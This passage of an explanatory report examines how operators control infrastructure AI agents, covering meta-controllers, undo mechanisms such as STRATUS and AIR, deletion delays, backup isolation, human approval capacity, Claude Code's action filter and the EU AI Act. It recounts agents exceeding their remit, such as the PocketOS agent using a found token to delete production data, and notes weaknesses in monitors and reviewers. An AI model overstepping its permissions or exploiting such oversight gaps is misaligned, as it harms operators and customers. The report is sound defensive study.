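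The agent must not be able to delete or edit that record, or it could remove its own meta-controller. Kubernetes documentation also advises restricting access to the place where the webhook runs. The meta-controller's permissions should be limited just as carefully. It can pause an agent with only the right to revoke that agent's access, but to reverse the agent's changes it needs permission to make changes itself. If it can reverse anything, a mistake in it could do more damage than a mistake in any other program in the cluster. Giving the reversing job to a separate program with a short list of permitted changes would limit the permissions the meta-controller needs.

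People can also be locked out. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed during its outages in November and December 2025. In the November outage, some customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare service that was down. The company has since built backup ways of authorising staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026.

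Such an emergency route is necessary, but an agent that finds the credential for it, as the agent at PocketOS found a token, can bypass all of the supervisor's rules. The credential should therefore be unavailable on any machine where an agent runs, and every use of it should trigger an alarm.

Restarting the supervisor can also cause problems. AWS manages its physical servers through leases, which are permissions that lapse unless a central program renews them every few minutes. An operator could control agents the same way, so that they lose access automatically if the meta-controller stops. During the DynamoDB outage, AWS's leases expired, and when the database returned, the central program had so many to restore that its attempts timed out. Each failure added another attempt to the queue. Customers could not start new machines normally, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers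 eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the program, and all the leases were back by 5:28 am, three hours after the database.

Google's Service Control had a similar problem in June. Its copies restarted together and overloaded the database they read from, so the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google's remedy is to make each program wait a random, increasing time before each retry, while AWS planned to slow incoming work as the queue gets longer. A meta-controller that has been down should likewise readmit agents a few at a time. It should also discard the requests that piled up during the outage, because the system may have changed since the agents made them.

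## Which actions can be undone, and how quickly?

A wrong action that passes every check does less harm if someone can reverse it. Engineers can restore a recorded state, run a new action that offsets the old one, or delay an action so there is time to cancel it.

### Restoring, compensating and delaying

Restoring a recorded state works best for configuration. If an agent cuts the checkout service from ten copies to one, someone only has to restore the old number, and the control loop starts the nine missing copies. Snapshots extend this method to stored data. According to IT Brew's *how reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026), the security company Rubrik released a "rewind" feature in August 2025 that can reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code. It relies on snapshots of systems that Rubrik's product already monitors.

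Other mistakes need a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one. If the agent rents twenty machines that nobody needs, shutting them down stops further charges, but the company still pays for the hours they ran. Delaying an action leaves less to repair, because somebody can cancel it before it fully takes effect.

| Mistake | Reversal | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
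| Checkout set to zero copies | Restore the recorded number | Orders that customers could not place |
| Twenty machines rented | Shut them down | The bill for the time they ran |
| Volume deleted, with a 48-hour delay | Cancel the deletion | Any downtime before the cancellation |
| Password written to a shared log | Replace the password | Anything an intruder did with the old one |

Restoring configuration brings back the instructions for running a service, but not what the service lost in the meantime. If checkout normally takes 20 orders a minute and has no running copies for six minutes, about 120 orders fail, and starting new copies doesn't recover them.

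Recovering lost data requires a backup, because recreating the record that describes a deleted volume produces an empty volume. With a backup every six hours, the company can lose up to six hours of orders. Even with a snapshot from just before the agent's mistake, restoring the whole database 20 minutes later discards 20 minutes of valid orders. Restoring can also be slow. Copying back 2 terabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes nearly three hours.

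Disclosing a secret is even harder to undo, because anyone who has read it still knows it. Replacing a leaked password prevents further use of it but does not undo a login that has already happened. Rubrik's Devvret Rishi told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are also harder to reverse.

### When the agent doesn't know what happened

Before undoing an action, an agent has to know whether it took effect. A server may carry out a request and then lose its connection before it can confirm. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with two small open models on 12 business workflows. The agents completed 84% of fault-free runs. When the researchers cut off the confirmation, the agents recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete.

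Agents that retried a request duplicated its effect in 53% of runs, for example by charging a customer twice. A private log of the agent's requests barely helped, because it could not show which requests had taken effect. On the three services that used an identifier to recognise repeated requests, every agent that could do the task recovered without duplicates. Repeated requests also caused no duplicates in the cloud, database-migration and code-versioning tasks, because the second request either overwrote the same state or broke a database rule.

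For the checkout service, "set the number of copies to fifteen" is therefore a safer request than "add five copies", because an agent can repeat it harmlessly. Setting a number is also safer for undo, because removing five copies to reverse an increase that never happened takes away capacity that customers need. The agent can avoid both errors by reading the current number first, then setting it back to ten.

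### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a system that AOI's developers used for comparison, relies on undo to make repeated repair attempts safer. It has four agents. One detects failures and another diagnoses them, both using read-only commands. A mitigation agent makes changes, and an undo agent reverses them.

STRATUS judges a repair by a severity score for the state s of the system:

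μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L.

A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service targets, and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If the whole system is down, the score is infinite. Each repair then follows the same procedure:

1. The mitigation agent records the state before it changes anything.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

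Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression. No plan can end with a higher score than it started with, so the score after each plan is no higher than it was at the start of the incident.

The rule limits how high the score can be after a plan ends, but not how high it can rise or how much harm the plan can do before then. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, and the change is kept. In another, a faulty program version raises it to 30, and undoing the change returns it to 15. Customers encounter the faulty state before it is undone, though the other agents never do.

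The undo mechanism is a stack, a list from which the newest entry comes off first. Each change adds an entry containing the affected record's earlier state. If the agent deletes one running copy of a program and then edits a Deployment twice, the undo agent reverses the second edit, then the first, then the deletion. It works through the whole stack mechanically. Chen and colleagues are exploring a version in which a language model chooses what to undo, but a model that misdiagnosed the fault could also choose the wrong entries.

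### What the guarantee assumes

The proof depends on three assumptions:

- Only one agent changes the system at a time. A lock enforces this among STRATUS's own agents, but it does not cover an autoscaler or an engineer. If an autoscaler adds four copies during a failed repair, restoring the old record would remove them.
- Undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS refuses some commands it cannot reverse, such as deleting a namespace, and makes others reversible. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.
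- Each plan has a limited number of commands. This is easy to enforce, though a single command can do a lot of damage.

Exact undo is the hardest of these to achieve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that application data and outside systems are difficult to restore. Undo also has to work after a complete outage, when the API server it needs may be down.

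The guarantee also depends on the quality of the score. If a repair clears an alert about slow pages but triggers one about the database, and both have the same weight, the score does not change and STRATUS keeps the repair. Damage that appears after the score is measured does not affect it either. AOI's developers observed corrupted state after some of STRATUS's repairs, which suggests that STRATUS's undo or its measurements sometimes miss damage.

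### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested three versions of STRATUS on two sets of faults, using the model GPT-4o. The table shows how many faults each version repaired.

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 faults) | ITBench (18 faults) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 (15.4%) | 2 (11.1%) |
| Retries without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 9 (50%) |
| Retries with undo | 9 (69.2%) | 9 (50%) |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless the agent first restored the original state, because without undo each attempt began with the damage from the last one. This is good evidence that undo helps with faults of this kind, but the difference comes from only six faults. The result also depended on the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. The full version solved 69% at temperature zero but only 33% to 56% at higher settings.

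On ITBench, undo did not change the number of repairs. In eight of the problems, the fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected programs, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarts might not fix lasting faults in a real system. STRATUS also detected many of its mistakes, such as naming a program version that did not exist, and corrected them on the next attempt.

The STRATUS paper argues that undo would protect a cloud even against side effects that trigger no alert. This holds for failed attempts, which STRATUS reverses completely before it retries. But if an attempt clears the alerts, STRATUS keeps the repair and any unnoticed side effects.

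Stronger models may need undo less to succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved its high score on the AIOpsLab repairs in the plain reference agent, which has no undo. Undo could still protect systems even if it does not raise success rates, but these scores do not measure how much damage the failed repairs did. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research, notes that the evidence for practices such as rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

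### AIR asks the agent to repair its own mistake

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) has the agent look for damage after each tool call and repair what it finds. Each rule is written in plain English and has three parts: the tool that triggers it, a condition to check, and a remedy. For example, whenever the agent runs Python code, one rule has it check whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. If so, the agent deletes the copy and looks for others. AIR then ends the original task and has the agent write a guardrail, a rule that blocks similar plans in future.

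AIR was tested with GPT-5 as a coding agent, a simulated household robot and a browser agent, on tasks designed to cause incidents. It detected 542 of the coding agent's 567 incidents, all 143 of the household robot's and 44 of the browser agent's 47. It raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, though the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks for other reasons.

Recovery was often impossible for the coding agent, whose work is the closest of the three to infrastructure. The paper marks 18 of its 25 incident types as irreversible, including deleting, reading and publishing sensitive files. These 18 types account for 445 of the 567 incidents. AIR detected all eight deletions of sensitive files but restored none, and could only write guardrails to prevent a repeat.

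Those guardrails worked well when the researchers reran the same 100 coding tasks. Incidents fell from 54 in the first round to six in the second and none in the third. Repeating tasks is an easy test, though, since a new infrastructure fault may look nothing like the last one.

The coding agent took about seven seconds to detect an incident and another 10.5 seconds to respond. That is quick enough to remove a stray file, but the check starts only after the tool has finished, so it can't prevent a deletion the first time. Safe household and browser tasks took about 40% longer because the agent waited for the checks.

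AIR depends heavily on the agent's own reasoning, because the agent decides whether something has gone wrong and carries out the remedy. Xiao and colleagues expect this to become less reliable on complex tasks and suggest sending uncertain cases to a person. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found that, when acting, agents often fail to recognise risks that they can identify in an abstract description. Asking a specific question after each action, as AIR does, may reduce this problem, but someone has to think of the question.

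In the main experiments, the researchers wrote the rules using the benchmarks' descriptions of the hazards. When GPT-5 wrote them instead, detection for the coding agent fell to 85%, and some remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. Without written remedies, successful recovery fell from 92% to 81% on household tasks and from 98% to 77% on browser tasks.

An infrastructure agent that has misdiagnosed a fault may misjudge its own repair for the same reason. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes restricting agents that recover cloud services to seven types of action, with ordinary code validating each choice before it runs. ARBITER's automatic restoration likewise doesn't depend on a model's assessment, since it responds to whether copies are ready. AIR's practice of ending the task would need to change for infrastructure, because the original outage may still be going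 on and somebody has to take over.

### Railway's 48-hour delay

Since the PocketOS incident, Railway's API has waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion request. According to Abdelwahab, deleting a volume used to delete its backups too, so Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

A delay of length D helps only if

D > T_notice + T_cancel,

where T_notice is the time until somebody discovers the mistake and T_cancel the time needed to stop the deletion. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday, and its customers were missing bookings on Saturday, so 48 hours would probably have been enough. It would not be enough for an archive that staff open once a month. Data that people rarely use therefore needs a longer delay, even though it may seem less important.

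The delay works best if the volume goes offline immediately but its data is kept, because people then notice the mistake while they can still reverse it. If the volume kept working until the delay ended, they might not notice until the data was permanently lost. A mistaken deletion still causes an outage, but a short one if somebody cancels the deletion quickly.

The agent must also be unable to shorten or skip the delay. If the same token allowed immediate deletion, an agent convinced that a volume was useless might delete it right away.

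### Why backups must be out of reach

Backups need similar protection, because an agent that can delete both the data and the backup can make a mistake permanent. Railway keeps its off-site disaster copies even for customers who have not set up their own backups.

Backups should be in a separate account, with no credential for it on any machine where the agent runs. Storing a copy in another building is not enough if the agent's credential works there too. The agent may need to create a backup before a risky change, but it should not be able to overwrite or delete one. The key that decrypts the backups needs the same protection, since losing it makes them unreadable. STRATUS's backup volume for deleted files would give little protection if the mitigation agent could also empty it.

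A live replica, a second database that continuously copies the first, protects against a broken machine, but it can't replace a backup because it also copies mistaken deletions, often within seconds. Operators also have to practise restoring their backups. Mastiff, the company that lost its television season, had a backup system that failed.

### What undo costs

Some deletions can't wait 48 hours. If an agent publishes a file of customers' medical details, leaving the file online for two days would be far worse than losing it. In most such cases, the system can block access immediately and keep the contents until the delay ends. Likewise, it can disable a leaked password at once while keeping a record of which programs used it. This isn't enough if an intruder has access to the storage itself, or if the law requires the company to destroy the data sooner. In those cases, a person with a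 separate credential should be able to delete the data immediately.

A delay can also hinder a repair. If a database stops because its disk is full, deleting old files frees no space until the data is gone. Moving the files to another volume, as STRATUS does, solves this if the other volume has room.

Keeping deleted data also costs money. A company that deletes v gigabytes a day and keeps them for d days stores an extra v × d gigabytes. At 500 gigabytes a day and a two-day delay, that is 1,000 gigabytes, which adds $100 to the monthly bill if storage costs 10 cents per gigabyte per month. This is cheap compared with losing a production database. A team that creates and destroys large test databases all day could pay much more and might reasonably exempt them from the delay.

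The ability to undo actions might also encourage agents to take more risks. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) compares this to moral hazard in economics, where people take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences. If a system quietly reverses an agent's errors, the agent's developer can let it guess more often, while others bear the extra computing costs and disruption. The paper proposes lowering an agent's reputation score each time its work has to be reversed.

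The argument is plausible for developers, who choose how many attempts an agent may make. It is less clear that a language model would become careless by itself, especially if its instructions and training never mention that undo exists. The paper offers no measurements and describes the question as largely unexamined. STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of the AIOpsLab repair problems, but Chen and colleagues designed it to retry, so the retries do not show that undo made its first attempts worse.

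Researchers could test directly whether knowing that undo is available changes how much harm an agent's first attempts do, by giving the agent the same faults in every run and telling it about undo in only half of them. Meanwhile, operators can discourage careless retries by counting each reversed repair as a failure and recording how many customer requests failed before the undo finished.

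## What can human review still do when agents act faster than people?

A reviewer can stop a wrong action before it runs, including an irreversible deletion. But the reviewer has to reach the request in time and then notice what is wrong with it. Both get harder as agents propose more actions.

### How many actions can people review?

Suppose a company runs twenty infrastructure agents, and each proposes 30 write actions an hour. That makes 600 actions an hour, or one every six seconds. Two reviewers are on duty, and each needs three minutes to read a request, look at the affected service and decide. Together they can handle

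2 × 60 / 3 = 40 actions an hour,

which is 6.7% of the total. Reviewing everything would take thirty people at all hours. If the two reviewers spent only 30 seconds on each action, they would still reach just 40% of them.

Suppose a filter sends 5% of actions to people and lets the rest run. That leaves 30 cases an hour, which the two reviewers can handle. But they see only the actions the filter flags, so every harmful action it misclassifies as safe runs without review.

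If N is the number of actions, p the share that would do harm, s the share of harmful actions the filter sends to people, and c the share of those that people refuse, then the number of harmful actions that still run is

N × p × (1 − s × c).

If agents take 600 actions an hour and 1% are harmful, there are six harmful actions an hour. If a filter sends 90% of those to human reviewers, who refuse 75% of the harmful actions they see, about two still run each hour. Perfect reviewers would cut this to 0.6 with the same filter, and a perfect filter would cut it to 1.5 with the same reviewers.

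The hourly average also hides bursts of cases. When a shared database fails, many agents respond to the same outage. If the hour's 30 cases all arrive at once, the last one waits 42 minutes before anybody reads it.

### What a filter misses

The best published figures on such a filter come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules first allow actions such as reading a file, and a language model checks the rest in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about that action at more length. The filter reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

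Anthropic tested the filter on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. With both stages, the filter flagged 0.4% of the ordinary actions but missed 17% of the harmful ones.

Claude Code's filter blocks the actions it flags, but a company could send them to human reviewers instead. In the example above, the first stage alone would send the reviewers about 50 harmless actions an hour, more than they can handle. Both stages together would send two or three, but would let through about one harmful action an hour. The right setting for this company is probably somewhere between the two.

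These rates may not carry over to infrastructure. The ordinary actions were mostly coding work, and with only 52 harmful cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the filter recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. A filter for infrastructure agents could make the same mistake by treating an engineer's request to get checkout working again as permission to delete a volume.

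### How carefully people review

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, but its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. If 97 of 100 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer also approves 97. Measuring how carefully people review requests means testing them with some that are already known to be dangerous.

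Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while the filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline fits what researchers call alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after seeing many that didn't matter. At the example company, each reviewer gets 15 cases an hour, so they would reach the fiftieth in less than three and a half hours.

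Anthropic published these results to justify making the filter the default. The testers were not working on their own systems, so they had little reason to worry about consequences. Those who had reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. An engineer responsible for a production database would probably be more careful, but the study can't show by how much.

The test also suggests that inattentive review adds little to a filter. The filter let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

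People judge agents' requests considerably better when they have better information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or refused requests from a simulated office agent. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, and each group used a different kind of prompt.

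| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating the consequence may also have helped, but after statistical adjustment the data are compatible with no effect.

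Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and the share is probably higher in daily operations. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which kept them alert, whereas a reviewer who sees one unsafe request in a hundred has much less reason to expect the next one.

Explanations can also worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. According to research that Hossain and colleagues cite, this can happen unless the explanations make the answer easier to check. In another study they cite, a display that helped people find errors in an agent's work faster also gave them false confidence.

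When prompts are too frequent, people often switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt. In 31, the user saw a prompt, but it contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

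*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. Before automating an action that an engineer has approved 500 times, a company should therefore check how those actions turned out.

### What a good approval request contains

Some harmful actions look harmless on their own. Suppose an agent changes the checkout service's database address to that of a test database. Three steps later, it asks to restart the service, which would put the change into effect. A reviewer who sees only the restart request will probably approve it. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action allowed by itself completes something the user has forbidden.

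The prompt shown to reviewers quotes the user's original restriction and names the exact action and its target. It then states the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones, for example "The checkout service will start using the test database," and links to the recorded steps that support the statement. A separate program records the steps, so the prompt doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

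That program detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test, and any violation it misses never appears in the prompt. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests, the same number as with a plain log.

For infrastructure, Podala Narasimha would also show who asked for the task, the agent's reason, and a preview of exactly what would change. Approvals in his design cover one exact action and then expire, which matters because conditions change. An engineer might approve two more copies of checkout at 10:00, when the database has 100 free connections. By 10:20 only 20 may be left, and the same action would overload it. A short expiry reduces this risk, and rechecking the number of free connections just before the action runs can reduce it further.

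*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone, which would help reviewers decide where to spend their three minutes.

The same study raises the question of what a refusal means when the agent can get the same result another way. If an engineer refuses a restart, the agent might edit a setting that causes one anyway. Claude Code's filter tells the agent why it blocked an action and instructs it not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. For production systems, it would be safer for one human refusal to pause the agent's changes to that service until the engineer has said what outcome to avoid.

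### Setting different levels of autonomy

Human reviewers can keep up only if most actions don't need their review. One way to do this is to set tiers of autonomy based on how risky an action is and where it takes effect. Podala Narasimha's rules, for example, differ between development, staging and production.

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs or metrics | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
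| Propose an edit for review | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person must accept the edit |
| Change the system directly | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

Tiers focus review on production, but they don't by themselves reduce the workload to what reviewers can handle. If half of the example company's 600 actions an hour affect production, reviewers still get 300 requests an hour and can handle 40. The tier also has to depend on what an action affects rather than where the agent is working. At PocketOS, the agent was working on a staging task when it deleted production data.

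*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. The system refuses the dangerous ones, lets the minor ones run, and sends the rest to a person. Adding one copy of a service in production could run automatically, for example, while a change to a database's structure would wait for approval. The drawback is that somebody has to classify every action correctly. Categories that are too coarse cause the system to block safe actions, and very fine ones are hard to maintain.

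### Approving a plan, a policy or a budget

A person can also approve a group of actions at once. Suppose the example company's agents group their 600 actions into plans of 20 steps, and each plan takes ten minutes to review. Two reviewers can then check 12 of the 30 plans an hour, which covers 40% of the actions instead of 6.7%. They also see how the steps fit together, so a changed database address followed by a restart is easier to notice.

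People seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of the rejected plans were surely sent back for a better design, not because they were dangerous, so the gap overstates how much safer plan review is. A plan is also based on the agent's initial assumptions. If the third step of a 20-step plan gives an unexpected result, the original approval shouldn't cover the remaining 17 steps.

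Writing a policy lets a person settle a whole class of actions in advance, but only if they are willing to decide. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements with 113 people who had no software background. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for.

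People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones, and people who reviewed only the actions a model referred to them blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only 39.6%. They set 81% of their rules to "ask me", which postponed the decision until the assistant asked. When it did, they approved 67% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action.

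Yan's study doesn't establish why the rule-writers were more lenient, and some of them were recruited later without random assignment. Engineers deciding about production systems may also behave differently. Still, operators can learn from the study that a policy saves reviewers' attention only for the actions it allows or denies outright.

A change budget, such as the limit of five extra copies of checkout an hour discussed earlier, lets an engineer approve a total amount of change in advance. It suits small changes that are easy to reverse, but not deletions, because a single deletion may cause the worst outcome.

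Review afterwards delays nothing and works well for finding repeated mistakes. If reviewers check a random 6.7% of actions and recognise 75% of the harmful ones, they have about a 5% chance of catching any single harmful action. If agents make the same mistake 20 times, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

For an irreversible action, though, the review comes too late unless the system delays the action's final effect, as Railway now does with deletions.

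Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something seems unusual. Watching and interrupting is a sensible way to supervise one agent working at a moderate pace. But if twenty agents together take one action every six seconds, a person who needs 30 seconds to understand an action will press stop only after the agents have taken five more.

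### What happened to code review when output doubled

Software development provides the clearest evidence of what a company does when reviewers can't keep up with the work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can examine before it joins the main version.

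The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, but He and colleagues attribute only part of this rise to AI because other things also changed at the company. Their main estimate of AI's effect is a 46% increase. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

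People then reviewed a smaller share of the work, and less thoroughly. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at around half of all pull requests. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The evidence from public projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did show such signs, but weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap. The rate was below 30% for a group the paper calls fleet operators, though it had been only about 50% for them even before agentic tools came into use.

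The decline in human review had no obvious effect on quality at He and colleagues' company, where the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. But the researchers point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, so they can rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a gradual decline.

These results apply only partly to operations. A company whose agents propose more changes than its engineers can read faces the same pressure, and will probably also turn to quick approvals and automated checks. The consequences may be worse, though. Code in a pull request isn't running yet, so automatic tests can find a fault before customers do, and the code stays the same while it waits for review. A direct change to a live service takes effect at once, and whether it is a good idea can depend on how busy the database is at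 that minute.

### Should production changes always wait for a person?

There is a good case for mandatory approval. A permitted action can still be wrong, filters miss some of the worst actions, and an engineer may know things that no measurement shows, such as a sale that starts in an hour. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though its own results favoured the filter. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the Kiro interruption, although The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents.

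Waiting for human approval can prolong an outage. In tests where software gave the approval, ARBITER restored a faulty release in about 80 seconds. If a person had taken five minutes to respond, the repair would have taken more than four times as long. At night, the person may first have to wake up and find out what has happened. Habibi and Leon-Garcia list timeliness among the requirements for such a system.

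A rough calculation shows when the wait is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is harmful, c the probability that the reviewer would catch it, h the harm it would do, w the length of the wait in minutes, and L the loss for each minute of the outage. Ignoring good repairs that the reviewer refuses by mistake, approval is worth the wait if

p × c × h > w × L.

Suppose checkout is down and the shop is losing 20 orders a minute, so a five-minute wait for approval loses 100 orders. If 2% of proposed repairs are harmful and the reviewer catches 75% of those, approval is worthwhile only when a harmful repair would lose more than about 6,700 orders. Deleting the order database would easily exceed that, but adding one copy of checkout almost certainly would not. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, the threshold rises to about 37,000 orders. Hurried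 approval during an outage can therefore cause the full delay while providing little protection.

When nothing is broken, L is close to zero, so waiting for review loses little beyond the reviewer's time. The argument about outages therefore doesn't justify letting agents make routine production changes without review.

The two positions conflict mainly over urgent repairs, and a company can settle many of those in advance. Engineers could agree that, during an outage, the agent may restore the previous release or add up to three copies of the service without asking. They would review each use of this permission within the hour. Deletions, changes to permissions and changes to a database's structure would still wait for human approval. Unforeseen repairs would also have to wait, but careful review is most useful there because nobody has yet considered what could go wrong.

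### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate, they must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

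Article 14 requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. A company could probably meet it with tiers, limits and a reliable stop command. An approval button would be weak evidence of effective oversight if reviewers pressed it 97% of the time without reading.

Most infrastructure agents probably fall outside this duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which can include cloud providers and data centres. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people's health and safety and property, such as systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. An agent that scales an online shop's checkout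 doesn't fit that description, while one that manages fire protection in a data centre could. Whether a cloud provider's general repair agent fits is less clear and would depend on what the provider intends it to do.

The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date covers the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and the 2028 date covers AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. An infrastructure agent that counts as a safety component would therefore normally come under Article 14 in December 2027.
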